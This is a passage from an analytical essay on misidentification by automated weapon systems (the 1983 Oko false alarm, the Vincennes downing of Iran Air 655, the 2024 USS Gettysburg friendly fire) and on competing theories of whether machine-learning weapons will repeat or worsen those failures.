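Shortly after midnight in Moscow on September 26, 1983, the satellite on watch was Cosmos 1382, almost 32,000 kilometres up. Forden and colleagues worked out that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, would have reached the sun. They think high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the sensor.

Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, so little reaches any one point. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds acted like mirrors and sent far more light towards the satellite. The designers had chosen the shallow viewing angle to keep sunlight out, but on this occasion it let more in. High clouds also have little air above them to absorb the reflected light.

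The software treated the bright spots as rocket exhaust. It reported one launch, then a second, and eventually five, as sunlight reflected off different clouds. Forden and colleagues do not give the confidence level the computer attached to these reports, but five detections were hardly stronger evidence than one, because the same satellite had made them all while pointed almost straight towards the sun.

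This explanation is a reconstruction, offered as a guess. Podvig gives it some support, writing that later explanations attributed the false alarm to software that could not properly handle reflections of the sun. The two accounts are consistent if the sensor detected real light and the software had no adequate way to tell it from a missile.

Soviet planners had intended radar to catch such errors. Podvig (1994) explains that satellites and radars were supposed to confirm each other because they worked on different physical principles, but the Soviet Union never completed the radar network and so relied more on the satellites. Even a complete network could not have checked the alarm immediately, since radar would have detected real missiles about 15 minutes after the satellite did.

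The officer in command, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and took no action. His reasoning fit Oko's design, perhaps better than he knew. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union required Oko to detect a massive attack, not isolated launches, so a report of five missiles deserved less trust than a report of hundreds. Petrov's argument would have been much weaker if sunlight reflected off many more clouds had made the system report many more missiles.

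### What the Soviet Union changed

Oko was already unreliable before the 1983 alarm. Only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Some destroyed themselves because each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground. The military still put the system on combat duty in 1982. Petrov believed that investigators later tried to blame him for flaws in equipment that others had rushed into service.

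Forden and colleagues write that in 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic. It saw the American missile fields from a very different angle, so a reflection that dazzled one satellite would not dazzle the other. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out these rare reflections.

The extra satellite is weak evidence for Forden and colleagues' explanation, although they treat it as a sign that they are right. The Soviet Union may have planned the second viewpoint before the alarm. Podvig's list of launches includes an attempt to reach this kind of orbit in 1975 and a satellite that entered one in March 1984, only six months after the alarm.

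### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. Seven minutes later two missiles from the ship hit the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his findings appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He had data that was often unavailable to investigators of the Patriot shootdowns, because Aegis had recorded every track's position, speed and altitude second by second, along with most of the operators' button presses. The recordings did not cover the consoles of the captain and his two senior officers.

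The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. Several members of the crew remembered something else:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude that Aegis recorded (feet) | Altitude that crew members recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10,000 | already falling |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 | between 6,000 and 10,000 |
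| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 to 7,800 |

These recollections shaped the first public accounts. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with the initial statement by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour. The ship's report that day gave a speed of 445 knots, or about 512 miles an hour, but Aegis had recorded about 380 knots.

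### What the Aegis displays left out

Vincennes's control room had four large screens, each 42 inches square, that showed the position, course and identity of every track. They could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on a small read-out at each operator's console, together with the track's speed, bearing, range and other details. The read-out gave no rate of climb or descent, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember an earlier altitude and compare it with the current one.

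The ship's captain, William Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on his crew for information about the aircraft. His chief adviser on air defence had a read-out directly in front of him but passed on reports of a descent without looking at it. He said later that he had no reason to doubt the people making the reports. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, reviewed Fogarty's report and concluded that a quick look at the read-out would have shown the officer that the aircraft was climbing.

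Crowe also reviewed the report and decided that Aegis had "performed as designed". Yet he recommended adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens and making crucial information easier to pick out. Both judgements can be right if the design itself was at fault. *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, including the Vincennes case, argues more generally that software can meet every technical requirement and still fail the people who use it. Such a word on the captain's own screen would have contradicted the reports he was hearing, but a number on a small read-out helped only someone who thought to check it.

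The controls were also difficult to use. One operator requested a targeting radar more than 20 times without success, because the air-defence coordinator had not completed the steps to authorise it. The coordinator pressed "ENGAGE" four times, and each time the console prompted him to select a weapon. He pressed the correct button three seconds after Rogers turned the firing key. Crist thought the coordinator was too inexperienced for the post.

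### A reply from the wrong aircraft

By then the crew had believed for several minutes that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The error began with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which aircraft reply to queries in several modes. Military aircraft use Mode II, and both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. The airliner replied only in Mode III, but the sailor responsible for identification saw a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14 to the control room.

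He had read the code from a separate device that queried aircraft at a chosen distance. When he selected the airliner, the device was set to the distance of Bandar Abbas, and it kept querying that area for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals much farther than normal. Fogarty therefore thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He also mentioned that the code might have been confused with that of an Iranian transport aircraft, but that aircraft took off about four minutes after the F-14 announcement, too late to have caused it.

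Aegis's main computer matched IFF replies to tracks and never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner. The crew instead believed a second source of IFF information, a device that did not check which aircraft had replied. Fogarty recommended making this device follow the selected track automatically.

Crowe argued that the error made little difference because Rogers would have treated an unidentified aircraft the same way. A standing order told crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and a sailor had given the airliner that label, its first hostile one, as it crossed the coast. Aegis also had an automatic rule for applying the label, but it applied to aircraft flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, at least three times the airliner's speed. Crist later directed his staff to correct the standing order.

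### Why the crew reported a descent

Investigators and historians still disagree about why the crew reported that a climbing airliner was descending. One explanation concerns the airliner's track number. Vincennes first numbered it 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, detected the same aircraft and numbered it 4131. The ships shared their tracks over a data link, so Vincennes's software matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later a British destroyer, HMS Manchester, sent out a track numbered 4474 for a friendly jet more than 100 miles away.

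According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about track 4474 and somebody correctly answered that it was descending at 450 knots, but track 4474 was an American jet.

Fogarty had rejected the idea of a mix-up on the data link, on the grounds that two aircraft never shared the number 4131. But someone could still have asked about the old number, 4474. His timeline shows that an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, between one and two minutes before the firing decision, and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 or 450 knots that crew members remembered.

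The timing suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Vincennes's system dropped the distant jet 40 seconds later, no later than about 06:53:45 by the investigation's clock. Fogarty found that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until roughly that moment and wrong afterwards. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The distant jet could have given someone the idea of a fast, descending aircraft, but it could not have supplied the altitudes that sailors called out in those last 20 seconds.

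A simpler mistake may explain the reports that the aircraft was descending. The sailor who made most of them called out its range and altitude as it approached. Fogarty suggested that he had given only the range and listeners had taken it for altitude, or that he had confused the two numbers on his read-out. According to Crist's review, the sailor reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly what someone would see if they read miles as thousands of feet while an aircraft approached. He also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but Aegis had it at nearly 13,000 feet.

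A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the sailor, under stress and already convinced that an F-14 was attacking, may have unconsciously altered what he saw to match what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Crist favoured this explanation. It helps to explain why nobody corrected him, but it is hard to test because it would account equally well for almost any mistake in the same direction.

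Some of the memories in the table may be of events after the launch. Fogarty concluded that one operator's figure of 7,800 feet was the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the first missile hit. That cannot explain the warnings given before the launch. Confusion of range with altitude seems the best explanation for those warnings, and the reused track number for the speed of 450 knots, but neither is certain.

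### Whether the altitude reports mattered

Crowe thought the reports of a descent were probably not decisive. Rogers had other reasons to fire, because the aircraft was heading towards him, had not answered repeated warnings and had come from an airfield that launched fighters. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system. Crist and Fogarty have the better case, because Fogarty also considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

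The crew of Sides had much the same information without the false reports. Two sailors said they had identified the aircraft as a regular commercial flight and told the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. Accounts differ on what the ship's commander, David Carlson, concluded. He told Fogarty that the aircraft posed no threat, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, he realised it was an airliner as the wreckage fell. The Naval History and Heritage Command says he recognised an airliner beforehand but kept quiet because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture than his own. If that account is right, the system's reputation discouraged a warning that might have saved the airliner.

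When the investigation came out, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for their operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy did not discipline anyone.

### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The group attacked Houthi targets in Yemen on December 21, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. At about 2 a.m. the next day, as F/A-18s returned to the carrier, Gettysburg fired a missile at one of them and then a second missile at another. The first jet's crew survived by ejecting before the missile hit. The second jet's pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. According to an Air Force Times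 report on the investigation that the Navy released in December 2025, the ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

Much of the equipment that should have identified these jets was unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation on several faults:

- Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft exchange positions and identities, had performed badly for weeks. That evening it was down for about three hours, and it came back roughly two hours before the shots.
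- The IFF system failed intermittently. Sometimes it displayed old replies or failed to display replies in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode. Sometimes it did not match replies to tracks from the network that combines radar data from different ships and aircraft.
- The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

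The Navy later found that software caused part of the IFF problem and that other ships had the same fault, which it has since worked to correct. The sailors on duty did not know that IFF was failing, so the lack of a friendly reply seemed more significant than it was, much as it had with the Tornado in 2003.

The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and Gettysburg then identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles. Neither TWZ nor Air Force Times makes clear whether software or a person applied these labels. The misidentification was a human judgement made with missing data if a sailor chose "cruise missile" for an unknown track, but it was partly due to an automated rule if Aegis assigned the label itself.

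The human failures are clearer. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group. One officer complained that their joint training at sea had lasted two days, which left no time to try a different approach when something did not work. The ship took no part in planning that day's attack. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to air defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. His crew later believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

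People were also slow to react once the mistake was apparent. Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

The investigators concluded that the captain was wrong to fire given all the information he had, and that action at several levels could have prevented the mistake. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him recover. The Navy had already removed him from command in January 2025.

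The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three causes: too little joint training, too little willingness on the cruiser to challenge decisions, and poor cohesion across the group. It leaves out the faults in IFF and Link 16. The full investigation gives a fairer account, because better training might have helped the crew notice that identifications were missing but would not have restored them.

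### Where each failure began

If the cloud explanation is right, Oko failed because of its detection rule. The sensor recorded real light, and the software classified it as rocket exhaust. The viewing angle made this mistake possible.

The team on Vincennes was wrong even though the radar and the main computer were correct. The display was the largest technical contributor to the error because the team could not easily see from it that a report of a descent was false. The IFF device first led the team to believe the aircraft was an F-14, and the data link may have added to the confusion by reusing a track number.

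The failure on Gettysburg began when IFF and the data link left friendly jets without a friendly label. The team then fired without knowing that this equipment was unreliable. A sailor on Vincennes could have discovered the mistake there by reading the altitude on the console twice, but the crew on Gettysburg would have needed to know that their display was incomplete.

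## The view that the old lessons carry over

Several writers on military technology expect weapons that use machine learning to fail in many of the same ways as older automated weapons, because they think a learned classifier would not have fixed much of what went wrong in the older accidents. In the Gettysburg accident, for example, it would not have fixed the poor training or the unreliable identification equipment.

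In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre wrote that complex rule-based systems and neural networks "share a common problem". Either can be too complicated for experienced operators, and sometimes even the engineers who built it, to understand, so it may do things nobody expected. One of his examples is a group of F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the International Date Line. Everyone knew about the line, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. Scharre thought neural networks made an existing problem worse.

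*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, puts more weight on institutions. Ding complains that people who discuss military AI concentrate on its novel features and forget that it "will be implemented as software programs". Armed forces will order much of that software from contractors, as they did with Aegis and Patriot. He expects that the old safety problems may return unless armed forces change how they buy software, because "new technologies cannot so easily escape deep-rooted problems".

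### Normal accidents

Scharre's argument draws on normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

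Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. It was complex, meaning its parts could affect one another in ways designers had not planned and operators could not see. It was also tightly coupled, meaning one failure led to the next with no slack in which to intervene. A system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff. Perrow called such accidents normal because they come from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

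The theory also implies that no way of organising the staff fully solves the problem. Tight coupling requires central control because small mishaps spread fast, but complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot who understand the equipment, and an organisation cannot fully have both.

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, because they are opaque and act fast. He says the problem may be "particularly acute in military AI applications", and adds that staff may not learn from near misses because it can be unclear what a near miss would look like. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) also predicts more normal accidents as AI components take on larger roles.

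Adding a second classifier to check the first might not help much. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns that backups add parts that can interact in hidden ways, and that they can encourage operators to take risks. Similarly, before Nathan White's death in 2003, a second Patriot battery's report made everyone surer of a missile that did not exist.

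The part of the forecast about speed is less secure. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out that automation can give decision-makers more time in a crisis if people use it well. A classifier that recognised an aircraft a minute sooner would give the crew an extra minute to think, unless commanders used that minute to fire earlier. Coupling therefore depends partly on how armed forces use the software.

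### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers, among them Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and the electricity grid to learn why some dangerous operations have so few accidents. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich summarises the habits they found in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). Staff in these organisations study every near miss and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They seek several explanations for anything odd, and a small group always keeps track of the overall situation. Teams practise improvising, and anyone can halt operations.

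On this theory, the safety of a learned weapon depends on the people around it. Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable, and illustrates this with face recognition. At 15 public events, police in South Wales used software that correctly identified 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. A police force could tolerate that error rate if staff checked every alarm. An officer whose body camera raised the same alarm during an armed confrontation would not have time to check it, even though the software would be equally accurate.

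Citing Scharre's later book *Army of None*, Dietterich also reports that the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on Aegis cruisers after Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. Gettysburg was an Aegis cruiser, and the Navy blamed the ship's 2024 accident partly on sailors' reluctance to challenge decisions. The practices may have lapsed aboard that ship, as a supporter of the theory would probably say, or they may never have been enough. Either way, an armed force that adopts good habits after one disaster cannot assume it will keep them for decades.

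UNIDIR doubts that these methods suit weapons that operate largely apart from people. For example, a commander might prefer radio silence to monitoring a weapon, because a signal could reveal an attack. Even an alert crew would then be of little use, because it couldn't see what the weapon was doing.

### Ding's lifecycle theory

Ding thinks both theories start too late, because they concentrate on what happens once a system is in service. His software development lifecycle theory covers the years before that. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the waterfall method, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and its users give most of their feedback during final testing. By then changes are slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found that 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that matter for safety come at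 the concept stage.

He describes three ways this leads to accidents. Designers produce confusing displays because they do not know how crews work. They miss hazards that users would have pointed out, such as Patriot crews leaving their computers on for days. When users report a fault, the design is too far along for anyone to fix it.

Ding's best evidence comes from Aegis. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. He remembers "literally screaming" at his boss about it. He also remembers that the Navy reviewed the requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Aegis went to sea without the indicator, and after the Vincennes disaster the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a very similar one. Jaffe told this story long afterwards,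 so hindsight may have shaped his account. But Ding also found that the official investigation mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, which suggests that the investigators hardly considered the designers' role.

The theory predicts that crews will find a learned weapon's faults too late if they see its classifier only in final testing, but that many of those faults should come out earlier if crews help from the start. The early decisions would include which examples to collect and which mistakes to count as serious, and crews have useful knowledge about both.

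### Human control as a formality

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that the problem people fear from future weapons already exists. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined in detail the Vincennes and Patriot cases and the shootdowns of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian one over Tehran in 2020. They conclude that decades of added automation have left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Operators spend most of their time watching, then have seconds to judge whether the machine is wrong, often without knowing how it reached its answer.

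Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile-defence system uses lethal force, but Bode and Watts note that nobody has defined the phrase. They quote John Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews, as saying that "a warm body at the system's control station" is about enough to satisfy it. They worry that states now accept this arrangement as normal without having debated it. If so, an armed force could install a learned classifier, keep the same operator and truthfully report that a human still makes the decision.

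The evidence shows that human control can become a formality, but not that it usually does. Stanislav Petrov disbelieved Oko's warning in 1983, and in 2003 a Patriot crew held its fire on White's flight leader despite orders to launch. Bode and Watts partly allow for this when they say that control has become meaningless "in some situations". Their catalogue can show how much of the work machines now do, but their detailed cases are failures, and those cases cannot show how often operators overrule the machine.

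### The common-cause argument

These writers disagree about which cause mattered most, but their reasons for applying the old lessons have the same form:

1. The old accidents happened largely because crews had little time, one failure quickly set off another, training taught people to trust the machine, and contractors settled the design before users could object.
2. Armed forces will put learned weapons into the same fast-moving fights, with similar crews and contractors.
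3. Changing the kind of software therefore leaves those causes in place.

Researchers on civilian AI reason similarly. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws seven lessons for AI from decades of work on accidents with automated systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) stresses that accidents can happen when no component has failed. Better scores on AUC, a common measure of classifier performance, would not prevent such an accident. The Vincennes shootdown comes close to being one, since the ship's radar and main computer had the airliner's altitude right throughout.

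Hesse's test is whether a known difference breaks the causal link, and it supports the argument for some accidents more than others. Making a launcher ready would have released the missile that killed White no matter what kind of software had reported the target. A sailor can misread range as altitude whichever classifier the ship uses. But the clock error at Dhahran was a specific arithmetic fault, and Oko's detection software apparently mistook sunlight for rocket exhaust. Different software might have removed those causes or replaced them with others.

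The Tornado case, in which engineers based Patriot's criteria on missiles from all over the world, falls in between. Bode and Watts write that the algorithm "was trained on a data set", which is wrong, since the British inquiry describes classification criteria and doesn't mention machine learning. The mistake is easy to make because a model trained on the same worldwide collection could have had much the same fault. But such a model might instead have learned to tell a descending Tornado from a missile by some difference the engineers had left out, and the accident isn't enough to determine which would have happened.

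Even where the old causes persist, accidents may be less frequent. A crew that trusts its screen too readily does less harm if the labels are right more often. Armed forces can use the argument to list the hazards to look for in a machine-learning weapon, but not to estimate how often those hazards will kill anyone.

### Whether the lesson fits any technology

A critic could reply that complexity, haste and poor training contribute to accidents of almost every kind, so the lesson reveals little about weapons. This criticism applies most strongly to normal accident theory. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record rules out a future accident. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins calls the theory's concepts ill-defined and says it covers only a very small category of accidents.

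The word "inevitable" conceals a great deal here. If each flight carries a small, independent chance p of a mistaken shootdown, the chance of at least one in n flights is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If every flight carries the same fixed risk of a shootdown, however small, the chance of at least one approaches certainty as the number of flights grows. Over the 41,000 coalition flights of 2003, a risk of one in 20,000 per flight, about what Patriot's record implies, gives an 87 percent chance of at least one shootdown. A risk of one in two million gives a 2 percent chance. Accidents are inevitable in the long run at either level of risk, but a commander could reasonably accept a system with the lower risk and refuse one with the higher.

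Perrow's normal accident theory was narrower than the version often applied to weapons. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he attributed the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to serious management failures and did not count them as normal accidents. Scharre nevertheless uses Challenger to illustrate the theory, and UNIDIR uses Chernobyl. Maas stays closer to Perrow's limits. He thinks a sentencing algorithm, for example, is less prone to normal accidents because courts act slowly enough for someone to notice an error.

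The charge of vagueness is also weaker once the three theories stand side by side. Ding sets out what each would lead an investigator to expect, and his scheme extends easily to a learned weapon:

| Theory | What investigators should find after an accident | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Small faults combined in a way nobody had foreseen, too fast to stop | Somebody had reported the problem beforehand |
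| High reliability | The crew lacked the training or authority to catch the error | An experienced crew, free to object, made the same mistake |
| Software lifecycle | Users could have exposed the problem early, but developers did not involve them in time | Users helped shape the design from the start and still missed it |

By this standard, normal accident theory fits the Patriot record less well than its popularity suggests. Scharre treats both shootdowns as normal accidents. Ding accepts White's death as the better fit of the two, since designers could hardly have foreseen false tracks from radar interference. Yet Patriot crews had encountered false tracks before the invasion. Although the exact chain of events was new, it began with a known problem that the Army could have warned its crews about.

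### Whether the cases were chosen because they ended in disaster

Finding haste and complexity in a handful of famous disasters does not show that they caused the disasters, because successful operations may have been just as hasty and complex. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation has improved safety in nuclear plants and airliners, which are also complex.

Ding has a partial answer, because one of his cases is a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops programs in short cycles with constant advice from users. The tool began to fail under the load, and the team fixed it within 12 hours with the users' help. The military directed 2,627 flights in total. Ding's theory would predict this success, but it is one operation with a planning tool, and he acknowledges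 that a failure would have had milder consequences than in his other cases.

He also has evidence from government auditors, who interviewed people about Aegis between September 1987 and March 1988. This was months before Vincennes fired, so knowledge of that disaster cannot have coloured the interviews. The auditors found that crews in sea trials could work out the direction, timing and type of the coming attack, which made the trials a poor guide to combat.

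Comparisons within a single episode also help. The Patriot crew that did not fire on White's flight leader saw the same wrong label as the batteries that reported White as a missile, but it had time to check the flight data. One comparison cannot show how often extra time saves an aircraft, but it is better evidence that time matters than even many disasters in which every crew was rushed.

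## The view that the old failures understate the new danger

According to the common-cause argument, the same problems remain when armed forces change their software: crews have little time, contractors don't consult them, and people habitually trust the screen. Other writers accept most of this but think machine learning itself makes matters worse. They consider Patriot, Aegis and Oko the easy cases because engineers could at least read the rules those systems followed.

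### From written rules to trained models

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made this argument to Congress in April 2026. It grants that autonomy in weapons is about half a century old and that the older systems caused tragic accidents. But those systems followed IF-THEN rules, and the group calls their logic "retrospectively legible" because engineers could trace an error after an accident.

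The group argues that learned systems are opaque and that their performance falls unpredictably when conditions differ from their training data, a problem known as distribution shift. In a new theatre, a model can be wrong and still assign full confidence to its outputs. The group's example is Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite images, which was of little use over Ukraine until it was trained on images from there. The group also argues that enemies will try to fool such models.

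*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should treat AI-powered weapons as a separate class. A system belongs to this class if it cannot work without machine learning and the learned part helps to choose targets or apply force, with or without human oversight. This definition excludes Patriot but includes a classifier used only to advise an officer.

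They also describe a hypothetical model trained on images from many climates but tested only in temperate Europe. Whenever it fails a test, developers adjust it, and each adjustment makes it better suited to Europe. It may end up worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them, and nobody finds out because nobody tests it there. Engineers could over-tune a written rule in the same way, but they would see which numbers had changed.

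The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, drew a similar contrast in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019). It wrote that air-defence weapons generally use simple rules, while machine learning would bring "a new dimension of unpredictability" because even the developer finds it hard to know what a system has learned. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) connects this unpredictability to the law of war, which forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. It says that using a weapon whose output its users cannot understand, predict or explain is like firing blind.

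Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former Navy fighter pilot, bases her warning on self-driving cars. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she reports that developers discovered the most common kinds of crash only after the cars were on public roads. She expects weapons that use machine learning to have similar hidden faults.

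### The argument in steps

Put together, these claims form an "all the more so" argument:

1. Weapons with simple, legible rules, working in narrow settings, still killed the wrong people.
2. Learned systems are less legible, and they are unreliable outside the conditions of their training.
3. Armed forces are putting learned systems into wider settings, including cities and ground combat.
4. These differences make mistakes more likely or more harmful, and no other difference makes up for them.
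5. Learned weapons will therefore fail more often, or with worse results.

The premises are all empirical claims, but the quality of the evidence for them varies widely. The historical record supports the claim about the old weapons, provided "narrow" means only that the sky contained few kinds of object. There were still many people in the air whom the weapons could kill by mistake. Iran Air 655 was an ordinary passenger flight, and in 2003 friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles over Iraq.

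Few would dispute that large learned models are harder to interpret than rule-based systems, since this follows from how developers build them. How unreliable they become in unfamiliar conditions has to be measured and will differ from one model to another.

The claim about wider settings is partly a forecast. According to the ICRC, armed forces still use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent, and people supervise almost all of them, although these limits are loosening. Cummings wrote in February 2026 that the vast majority of AI in weapons was still rule-based. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe more activity, listing 26 military systems, 14 of them deployed. But their table covers "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities", and a drone can be unmanned without using a learned model to pick its targets.

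The fourth step is the weakest, because it assumes that any advantages of learned software are too small to make up for its new weaknesses. Learned software can pick up distinctions that engineers never thought to write down, as it might have done with the descending Tornado.

"More often" and "with worse results" also need separate evidence. In a June 2026 letter to Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that AI's weaknesses become unacceptable once a system helps decide whether to kill someone. That is a good reason for caution, but the stakes were just as high with Patriot, so it doesn't show that learned weapons are worse.

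### New software and new settings

The argument tends to merge two changes, from written rules to trained models and from the open sky and sea to cities and ground combat. Either can happen without the other:

| | Sky, sea or space | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| **Written rules or a simple trigger** | Aegis, Patriot | Landmines |
| **Learned model, at least in part** | The Missile Defense Agency's object-classification software | Lancet, a Russian attack drone that reportedly uses AI to find targets |

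Landmines are the most instructive case because their simple logic did not prevent harm when they were in the wrong place. The ICRC counts them as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons because nobody chooses the victim at the moment of the explosion. The trigger can be as simple as exploding when something heavy enough presses down, so anyone can understand it and predict what the mine will do when stepped on. Yet armies used mines with far fewer restrictions than air-defence weapons, and the harm led states to negotiate a prohibition on anti-personnel mines.

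The number of wrongful attacks depends on the setting as well as the weapon's accuracy. If a weapon assesses N people or objects that it should not attack, and has a chance p of wrongly attacking each one, the expected number of wrongful attacks is N × p. With 40,000 friendly flights and a chance of one in 20,000, which is close to Patriot's record in 2003, the result is two. Suppose a learned system is five times as accurate, with a chance of one in 100,000 (all the figures for this system are invented). Over the same 40,000 flights, it would make 0.4 wrongful attacks on average. In a city where it assessed four million vehicles and passers-by, it would average 40, which is twenty times the figure for the less accurate system.

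A city may also raise p, because whether something is a military target can change. A warship is always one, but a house becomes one only because of how somebody is using it, and a soldier who surrenders stops being one. A weapon compares what it senses with a stored description of a target, and the ICRC doubts that any such description can keep up with these changes after the weapon has been switched on. This objection applies to both written and learned descriptions.

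Those who hold the view can reasonably reply that learned software makes the wider settings possible. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that such software can track hidden vehicles and people, whereas older systems followed missiles and jets in empty air. Engineers would struggle to write rules that pick out a half-hidden truck among rubble. Armed forces will therefore tend to get learned software and wider settings together, and a forecast should count both.

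The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, though. If the setting causes most of the harm, limits on where a weapon may operate and what it may attack will save more lives than a requirement that its software be explainable. The ICRC asks for both. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, another paper by Cummings, gives some support to putting the setting first. She accepts that ordinary machine learning has been very reliable at narrow drone tasks and might cope with striking a building on a sunny day, but she expects more errors as the scene becomes more changeable and uncertain.

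### Tracing a failure and predicting one

An accident can be explainable afterwards even if nobody could have predicted it. The Army had Patriot's code but learned of the clock error from Israeli recordings, and its officials still misjudged how long crews would leave the system running.

Calling the old failures "legible" also overstates how traceable they were. Investigators needed both the code and a record of what the system had received. Vincennes had such a record, but the Patriot battalion in Nathan White's case did not. The explanations for the Patriot's false track and for Oko's false alarm are still guesses.

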